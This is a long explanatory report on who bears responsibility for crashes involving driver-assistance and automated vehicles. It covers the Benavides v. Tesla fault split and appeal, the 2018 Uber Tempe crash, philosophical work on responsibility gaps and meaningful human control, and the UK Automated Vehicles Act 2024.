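Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the harm a victim has suffered. The jurors put a dollar value on the whole harm, and Tesla had to pay the share that matched its percentage of the fault. The rule that divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage is called comparative fault.

CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the exact judgment as $242,570,000. That is $200 million in punitive damages plus $42.57 million, Tesla's 33% share of the $129 million in compensatory damages. Tesla's motion gives Angulo's total damages as $70 million, so the other $59 million was for Benavides's death.

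| Plaintiff | Total damages | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Both | $129 million | $42.57 million |

McGee's 67% share came to $86.43 million. The judgment does not require Tesla to pay it, and the plaintiffs cannot simply collect it from McGee either, because he had already settled. Each percentage point of fault shifted from McGee to Tesla would have cost the company another $1.29 million.

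It also mattered that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. Many states bar injured people from recovering anything if they bear more than half of the fault. If McGee had been injured and had sued in such a state, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from any compensation. His fault limited what the two bystanders could get from Tesla but could not eliminate their claim. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

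Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct and aim to deter similar conduct by others. The jury therefore did not reduce the $200 million by McGee's share, and since McGee was not a defendant, Tesla was liable for all of it. Punitive damages also require a higher standard of proof. Florida requires "clear and convincing" evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts have compared the necessary level of negligence to that for criminal manslaughter.

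Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because, as WSHB explains, the evidence about marketing, design and warnings could show that Tesla knowingly disregarded safety risks. Marketing that McGee never saw could still be evidence of what Tesla knew about how people might use its cars, though it could not have caused his mistake. According to Marquette Law School, the plaintiffs also stressed Tesla's history of crashes and suggested that the company had deleted data.

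### What the percentages measure

The 67% and 33% are the jurors' comparison of how far each party was at fault. They do not measure each party's physical contribution to the crash or estimate how often it would have happened with a better car. If a timely warning would have made McGee brake, the crash depended on both his inattention and the missing warning, and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. A jury could believe that better monitoring would almost certainly have saved Benavides and still assign most of the fault to McGee, who was looking at the floor.

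The jury also had to compare two different kinds of failing. McGee was careless, while the plaintiffs' claims against Tesla rested on strict liability, which did not require proof that the company had been careless. There is no common scale for weighing a driver's inattention against a product defect, so another jury could reasonably have chosen 25% or 45% on the same evidence.

Tesla's 33% share of the fault also does not, on its own, show whether the jurors objected most to the choice of roads, the monitoring, the braking or the warnings. An engineer would need to know this to fix the car. The software has no percentage of its own because the law treats its behaviour as part of Tesla's product.

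A party can owe the most money without bearing most of the fault. Tesla bore a third of the fault, but punitive damages raised its bill to nearly twice the jury's estimate of the plaintiffs' entire loss. Those damages gave Tesla a strong financial reason to change its design, even though the jury blamed the driver more, as Awad and colleagues would expect.

### The appeal and the Banner decision

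Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), the federal appeals court that covers Florida. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

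Much of the appeal concerns the $200 million. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but the result depends on which compensatory figure a court uses. Three times the plaintiffs' full loss of $129 million is $387 million, which is well above the award. Three times Tesla's own share is $127.71 million, which is well below it. Tesla argues for the lower figure. It also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than the amount of its compensatory share, and that it should owe no punitive damages at all. The possible results are far apart:

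| If the court accepts | Punitive damages | Tesla's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict as it stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| An amount equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.57 million |

On the lower reading of the cap, the fault percentages therefore affect punishment as well as compensation. Each percentage point of fault the jury assigned to McGee would reduce the maximum penalty for Tesla's conduct, even though his mistakes don't make that conduct better or worse.

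The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on punitive damages, supported Tesla in a July 2026 brief. It proposes barring punitive damages in strict-liability cases if the manufacturer followed industry standards, if it took steps to reduce the risks, or if someone else was mainly responsible for the injury. Following industry standards is a reasonable sign that a company was not reckless. The third condition is harder to defend, because a manufacturer that knowingly ignored a lethal defect would escape punitive damages whenever a driver was mainly responsible for the injury.

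The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups, defends Tesla on liability too. It warns that companies will abandon useful safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. The concern is valid if juries punish companies merely for offering driver assistance. But two of the plaintiffs' main complaints were about where and how Tesla let people use Autopilot, and a company could address them by limiting the feature rather than removing it. Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said after Bloom's ruling that Tesla had released a defective system before it was safe.

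Tesla relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision by a Florida state appeals court. According to Jin and Levine, Stephen Banner died in 2019 when his Model 3 drove under the trailer of a truck that had turned onto the road north of Miami. The trial judge ruled that the plaintiff could seek punitive damages for intentional misconduct and gross negligence. The appeals court disagreed, noting evidence that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with industry and regulatory standards. It added that Florida courts had "all but eliminated" punitive damages in strict-liability cases over car defects.

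A federal court hearing a case under Florida law has to apply it as Florida's courts would, so *Banner* is a serious threat to the $200 million. It is less of a threat to the $42.57 million, because the ruling concerned punishment and did not decide that Autopilot was free of defects. The plaintiffs can also point to differences, such as McGee's 23 recorded lockouts. It is harder to say whether these differences are enough to show something close to manslaughter than whether the jury could find a defect.

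Tesla settled other cases during the appeal. One involved Johna Story, who had left her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around an earlier crash when a Tesla using FSD hit and killed her in blinding sun glare. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver, and the terms of the settlement were not disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Another involved a driver who died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a parked fire engine with Autopilot on, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Settlements can compensate families sooner than a trial and an appeal would, but they leave no public finding on how a jury would have divided the fault, so *Benavides* remains unusual evidence on that question.

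### Who holds the record of who was in control

The crash in Katy, Texas, shows how much can depend on a car's own data. The driver said the car was driving itself, and Tesla said the driver had overridden the software. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy posted on X the car's speed, 73 mph, and its accelerator position to support the company's account. Federal investigators later confirmed that the driver had fully pressed the pedal, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

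The pedal data are strong evidence about who controlled the car's speed, but they do not prove that the driver was lying. A driver can switch a system on, override part of it and still believe that it is driving. In Key Largo, McGee overrode the cruise control for at least the last 20 seconds, while Autopilot kept steering until just before impact. But he pressed the accelerator no more than 20% of the way, the Katy driver pressed it fully, and the two cars ran different software. An investigator would also need the record of steering commands to find out whether the software in Katy contributed to the failure to turn. Even with a complete record, the investigator could not tell whether the driver had meant to press the brake.

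Tesla could publish its figures quickly because it had access to the car's data. The company is therefore a defendant that also holds evidence, and it can choose which figures the public sees first. The speed and pedal position that Elluswamy posted both suggest that the driver was at fault.

Both sides in *Benavides* used the same kind of data. Tesla used it to show that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and his hands on the wheel. The plaintiffs used it to show that he had been locked out 23 times and that the car had detected a pedestrian and the Tahoe without warning him. Tesla replied that these detections came from "shadow mode", software that collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer. If so, Tesla had software in the car that detected the danger but had not connected it to the brakes.

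The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding or destroying data from McGee's car. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom rejected the claim that it had done so in bad faith and found that the plaintiffs had suffered no legal prejudice. She still let the jury hear evidence about how Tesla had handled the data, which Tesla gives as one reason for a new trial. Tesla is right that such evidence can anger jurors without helping them judge the car's design, but the jurors also had to decide how far to trust data that Tesla had held.

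Data can also leave the central question open. The NTSB reported on the pedal in Katy within weeks, but six years after the crash in *Benavides*, with the car's records in evidence, the two sides still disagreed about whether a light press of the accelerator had switched off the emergency brakes.

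## The Tempe crash and the dispute over responsibility gaps

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. No automated test vehicle had killed anyone before. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat. Unlike McGee in the *Benavides* case, she was at work, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Uber had developed the software, fitted it to the car, hired the operator and written her instructions, so one company held most of the roles that can carry some responsibility for a machine.

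### What the software detected

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses Uber's data to reconstruct the crash. The software combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar (laser distance measurement). It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of that kind of object.

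| Time before impact | Label for Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | Radar detected her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 seconds | Other | The software predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Vehicle or other, changing several times | It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | It again predicted that she would stay still, then that she would travel along the next lane |
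| 1.5 seconds | Other | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | She was fully in the car's path, and the software began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 seconds | Bicycle | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it had consistently labelled the person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

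Uber knew that people jaywalk. It had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalkers. Operators also told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers during tests.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. They defined an emergency as a situation requiring deceleration greater than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

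When the pause began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Constant braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph. But if deceleration could increase at only 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. Removing the pause would have helped much more if Uber had also raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could increase, and Uber made both changes after the crash.

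The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

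### The operator and her employer

Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

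It is less certain what she was looking at. Records show that her account streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). The camera facing her did not show where the phone was. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. If her lawyers were right, she was still looking away from the road, but partly because of her employer's messages.

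Uber banned phone use at the wheel but seldom checked whether operators obeyed. It had cameras facing them, and managers who reviewed the footage, usually after a report of misconduct, caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. The company had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager for its road tests. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

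The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against inattention, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Readers can still easily mistake its findings for a ranking of blame, because the operator comes first.

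The website Visual Expert argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. As claims about causes, both can be true, because a person can cause a crash by failing at a task most people would fail at. They conflict only if "probable cause" also means that Vasquez deserves most of the blame. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote separately that both Vasquez and Uber's managers had become complacent because the tests had been going well.

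### One conviction and one settlement

Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its Arizona tests. Because of the settlement, no jury divided the fault between the company and its operator. The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber and passed the criminal case to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her short letter gives no reasons, so it does not show whether she thought Uber had acted lawfully or only that the evidence was too weak.

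In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that the prosecutor told the court she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee. Streetsblog NYC's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) had earlier reported that safety advocates objected to the charge because it left out her employer and the car's designers.

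### Whether learning machines leave a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argued that a machine that learns can come to follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict, so its maker and operator both lose the control that normally makes them responsible. In a passage quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025), Matthias writes that a gap opens when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

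Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon commits a war crime. Its programmers could not predict its choices and may have warned the army about its limits. The officer who deployed it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

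Uber's software fits Matthias's description only in part. Engineers may have been unable to predict in detail how the software would change its labels. But people had decided that it should discard an object's history when the label changed, that it should not expect jaywalkers, and that it should wait a second before braking. Those decisions made the labelling errors deadly, and Uber could have foreseen the danger. Sparrow's argument fits even less well. It concerns a weapon with no human supervisor. Its programmers can also pass responsibility to a separate buyer by disclosing the weapon's limits, whereas Uber both developed the software and put it on the road.

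In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a distinct responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including demanding reasons from people and imposing consequences on them. When one practice does not suit a case, another may, and he is willing to extend some of them to machines. The response to the Tempe crash included all of these practices. Investigators demanded explanations from Uber, a court sentenced Vasquez, and engineers corrected the software.

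On this view the crash left no gap, but the fact that there was a response does not show that it reached the right people. Calderonio objects that theories centred on giving reasons pay too little attention to who had the power to cause or prevent the harm. He also warns that the opposite approach, which keeps people in control of everything the machine does, could lose the benefits of automation.

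Peter Königs, another sceptic, asks in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) exactly when gaps are supposed to occur and why anyone should worry about them. The Tempe crash gives reason to ask the first question. It caused one of the best-known deaths involving an automated car, yet several people had made decisions that one could reasonably criticise.

### Blame on the nearest person

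Madeleine Elish's concern is almost the reverse of Matthias's. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that after an accident with a complex automated system, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

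The criminal outcome in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, but she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, whereas Elish's typical operator could have done little. Vasquez was responsible for part of what happened. The stronger complaint is that prosecutors charged no one else, even though Uber had removed the second operator, seldom reviewed the camera footage and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

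In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of people who supervise drone swarms, Longo (2026) recommends that organisations define in advance what each role must answer for, because otherwise blame tends to fall on the operator. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, and criticise companies for passing the control of risk down to operators and users. Uber's one-second pause is an example, because it worked as intended and left the operator to handle an emergency without knowing about it.

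### Welcome gaps and gaps in control

John Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some are welcome. A tragic choice is one in which every option wrongs somebody, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. People who make these choices can feel guilty for years even if they chose as well as anyone could. Delegating some of these choices to machines might spare people that guilt, though Danaher recognises that it also has drawbacks.

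This does not excuse Uber. Braking for Herzberg would have wronged nobody, so the crash did not involve a tragic choice. The engineers had to trade off false alarms against missed hazards, but they made that decision themselves, with time to think. It would be a mistake to let a company describe an ordinary design decision as a tragic choice just because the result was tragic.

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are nobody's fault, and the blame for the rest is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real danger is a "control gap", which exists when a machine controls its own behaviour less well than it should and so exposes people to an unacceptable level of risk.

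Tempe is a clear example of a control gap. The Volvo's ordinary safety system would probably have done better than the software that replaced it. Uber's changes show that the gap could be narrowed. In the company's simulation, software from six months later began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The approach still requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. That was easy here because the test car lacked protection that was standard on the same model. It will be harder when an automated car is safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous in a few situations.

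### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands its abilities and effects and knows that others can fairly hold them responsible for those actions.

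A system can meet these conditions without a person steering or approving each action. A lift, for example, can track its passengers' reasons without any of them working the motor. Putting someone beside a brake pedal is not enough to meet the conditions.

Uber's software failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a strong reason to avoid hitting people who cross the road, wherever they cross, but the software did not respond reliably to it. The software did respond to the engineers' wish to avoid false alarms, at the expense of this much more important reason.

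The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez knew that her job was to intervene, and the NTSB found that she was knowledgeable about how the system worked. On paper, this makes her the responsible person, but the condition also requires a real ability to fulfil the role, and Uber had given one person a task that the agency considered very difficult for anyone. None of her managers had the sole job of assessing the risks. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber later acknowledged underestimating how hard the operators' work would be. It is therefore doubtful that anyone at the company fully met the condition, although several people were at fault.

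That combination is possible because tracing concerns a system's design before anything goes wrong, while blame concerns what people did. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci allow for such differences in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by separating problems that earlier writers had treated as one.

| Kind of gap | What is missing | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Little sign of a gap, since both Vasquez and her managers neglected known risks |
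| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own conduct when they act through the machine | A partial gap, since engineers could explain the one-second pause more easily than the changing labels |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | A serious gap before the crash, since Arizona required no safety plan for tests with a person on board |
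| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to fulfil them | The largest gap, among both operators and managers |

Closing one responsibility gap may leave another open. The conviction gave the public someone to blame, but it did not make Arizona review tests in advance. In November 2019 the NTSB found that the state had no process for approving tests and recommended that it introduce one.

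The positions differ more if we suppose that Vasquez was watching the road, expected the car to slow down, and braked half a second too late. Convicting her would then be a clear case of Elish's crumple zone. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's criticism of the software would not change, because the software would be just as poor at avoiding pedestrians. There would still be no gap of Matthias's kind, since the managers' decisions would be the same. Such a gap would require the fatal behaviour to come from something the software had learned that no reasonable test would have revealed.

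### Measuring meaningful human control in a simulator

Designers need to know in advance whether a new system will leave people in meaningful control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering-wheel data could help to show this. They put 24 people, aged 23 to 36, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic.

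Each participant drove once without help and eight times with automated steering. In four of the automated drives, the driver and the software could apply force to the wheel at the same time, which is called haptic shared control. In the other four, they traded control. If the driver pushed the wheel harder than a set force, the software switched off until the driver had eased off for more than a second. On every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10.

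Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, stayed further from a collision, and used less force at the wheel. Part of the difference in reaction times may come from the measurements, because the researchers identified the start of a driver's response differently in the two modes. In exploratory comparisons, drivers also felt more in control and understood the car better under shared control. The researchers did not correct these comparisons for the number of tests they ran, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

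The link between behaviour and perception was much weaker. George and colleagues had predicted 15 relationships between the steering data and the ratings, and the data supported only one. In that one, the more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. In fact, the software followed a fixed path and never adapted to the driver. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control. A manufacturer that relied on how drivers feel could therefore approve a system that leaves them less able to prevent a crash.

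Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, with no significant difference between them. This may be because the researchers had told them that the automation could fail and that they had to intervene. An operator can therefore fully accept a duty without having a good chance of carrying it out. The questionnaire measured awareness of responsibility, but not whether anyone could trace a crash to the right person afterwards, which the tracing condition also requires.

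The sample was small and came mostly from one university, and the motorcyclist was simulated, so drivers could not hurt anyone. The frequency of failures limits the comparison with Tempe more. These drivers faced eight failures in less than 15 minutes and knew to expect them, whereas Vasquez had completed her route 73 times in autonomous mode.

### When a duty to monitor is fair

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and similar systems, argues that designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the parts they could not automate: watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over is also difficult, because operators lose skills they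 rarely use and need them most when something unusual has gone wrong.

When a company improves its software, its operators can become less able to catch the errors that remain. The NTSB cited research showing that people are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare, and it judged that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation.

Vasquez's job included an easy duty, to leave her phone alone, and a very hard one, to stay ready for a rare failure throughout a long shift. The prosecutor combined the two in the phrase "one job". It is still fair to blame Vasquez for breaking the phone rule, whatever one thinks of the harder duty. An operator whose attention had simply drifted, like the mind-wandering drivers in Beckers and colleagues' experiment, would have a better defence.

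*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. It would have been unreasonable to expect her to respond to the alert, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But she would have had at least 2 seconds if she had been watching the road, so the case against her depends on her duty to watch rather than on how she reacted to the alert.

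A duty to monitor is fair only if whoever imposes it also makes it achievable. Uber's changes after the crash show what that involved, and none of them required a scientific breakthrough. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2. A camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also reduced the top test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

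Vasquez had three weeks of training, an employer that could check on her, and pay for keeping watch. Someone who buys a car with driver assistance may have none of these, yet has the same duty to supervise it, often for years. The case for strictly enforcing that duty is weaker for private drivers than it was for her. Some lawmakers have responded by giving the person in the driver's seat immunity while certain automated systems are driving.

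## Laws that decide in advance who answers

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives such an immunity to people at the wheel of a car that is driving itself in Great Britain. It requires a named company to take responsibility for a self-driving car's behaviour before anyone may use the car, and it sets out when responsibility passes to the person inside. In *Benavides*, by contrast, a jury divided the fault six years after the crash.

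The immunity covers only vehicles that pass a "self-driving test". To pass, a vehicle must have a feature that can drive it safely and legally, in approved places and conditions, without anyone watching the road in order to intervene at once. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) would fail because its driver has to watch the road, and Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed for the same reason. Parliament gave no immunity to people who supervise cars like these, so they remain liable as ordinary drivers.

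### The company behind the car

Each approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer. This company has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to pass the test. It also needs a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. In its December 2025 call for evidence on the details, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the Department for Transport says the company should be able to afford software updates throughout the vehicle's life, as well as any penalties.

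If a car drives through a red light while its self-driving feature is on, it commits a "traffic infraction", because a human driver who did the same would commit an offence. The government can then fine the company based on what the car did, without evidence that an engineer was careless. It can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, which could cost a company with thousands of identical cars far more than a fine. Separate inspectors investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

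Victims of accidents with automated vehicles get compensation under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that this law confirmed the role of insurers in paying it. The insurer pays first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective.

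### The person in the driving seat

While an approved feature is driving, the person at the wheel is the "user-in-charge". They must be in the car and in a position to take control, but not controlling it. They commit no offence through the way the car drives. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, they do not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen. They must stay awake, sober and in the driving seat, and may not use a mobile phone.

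Parliament left users responsible for several things they can control. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking if the user has left the car. It does not protect a user who tampers with the car to make the feature work outside its approved area. A user who switches the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state commits a separate offence, which can carry life imprisonment if someone dies.

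A user who claims the immunity in a criminal trial must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The best evidence will usually be the car's records, but the company that holds them may have an interest in showing that the user was driving. The Act lets the government require companies to collect and share such data. Those rules will largely determine how useful the immunity is to someone in the Katy driver's position.

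### One journey through a handover

A car hands back control by issuing a "transition demand", which tells the user to take over by the end of a set period. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but does not fix the number of seconds. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends. In the following invented journey, the car can drive itself on motorways in clear weather, and the period is 10 seconds.

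| Time | Event | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | The driver sets off for the motorway | The driver |
| 8:20:00 | The driver switches on the self-driving feature | The company |
| 8:50:00 | The car meets fog and issues a transition demand | The company |
| 8:50:06 | The user takes the wheel | The user, who is now the driver |
| 8:50:10 | If the user has not taken the wheel, the period ends and the car gives another signal | The user loses the immunity, but the company can still be answerable too |

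Suppose the user takes the wheel at 8:50:06 and, one second later, hits a lorry that the car had been following too closely. The user is driving again but keeps the immunity for this crash if it resulted from the car's earlier driving and not also from careless driving after the handover.

If the user does nothing, the immunity ends at 8:50:10. Prosecutors must still prove an offence, and they cannot treat everything the car does as the user's own act. The car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond. If it breaches that requirement by stopping suddenly in the fast lane, the user is immune for any offence that results. The government can fine the company for whatever the car does while the feature remains on, so the user and the company may both be held responsible for the same few seconds.

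These rules make it hard for a company to pass responsibility to the user just before a crash, because only a demand to take over that meets the legal requirements can end the user's immunity. In Key Largo, Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. A demand issued that late would not give anyone time to prepare.

However, nobody has settled how much time users need to take back control. The Department for Transport was still asking for evidence on how safely people resume control after doing something else. If the period is too short, users would be in the same position as the drivers in Beckers and colleagues' stories, who had to take over immediately.

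The authorisation must also state how the feature switches on and off. The NTSB and Tesla disagreed about whether FSD was engaged in the Katy crash. Under the British scheme, a court could check the authorisation to see whether pressing the accelerator switches the feature off, then check the car's log to see whether the driver had pressed it.

### Cars with nobody in charge

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so the Act makes a second company responsible, the "licensed no-user-in-charge operator". This operator is a deployer, not a person at the controls, and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Anyone who uses a vehicle without a driver or a licensed operator overseeing it can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if the vehicle kills someone.

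The self-driving entity is still responsible for how the taxi drives. It avoids a fine for a traffic infraction only if the deployer's breach of its licensing requirements was the sole cause.

### What is in force in late 2026

Britain does not yet have any authorised self-driving entities or users-in-charge. The government cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and it has so far published only a draft, in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft would require self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. It leaves the safety of handovers to other rules. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

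Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records that the part of the Act covering permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. In London, the government can grant a permit only with the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that Transport for London had not said when it would publish guidance on how it would decide whether to consent.

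Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without using this route. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that their cars have ordinary private-hire licences, so a human driver must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. The driver's legal position is much closer to Vasquez's in Tempe than to the immunity Parliament designed.

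From 7 January 2027, new UK rules will restrict how companies market automated vehicles. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, the apparent aim is to distinguish cars that drive themselves from those that only assist a driver. A driver who mistakes an assisted car for a self-driving one may stop watching the road without immunity.

### What remote staff can do

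Driverless taxis are a good test of this scheme because people can influence them from hundreds of miles away. In February 2026, the US robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question, an agent answers it, and the software decides whether to use the answer.

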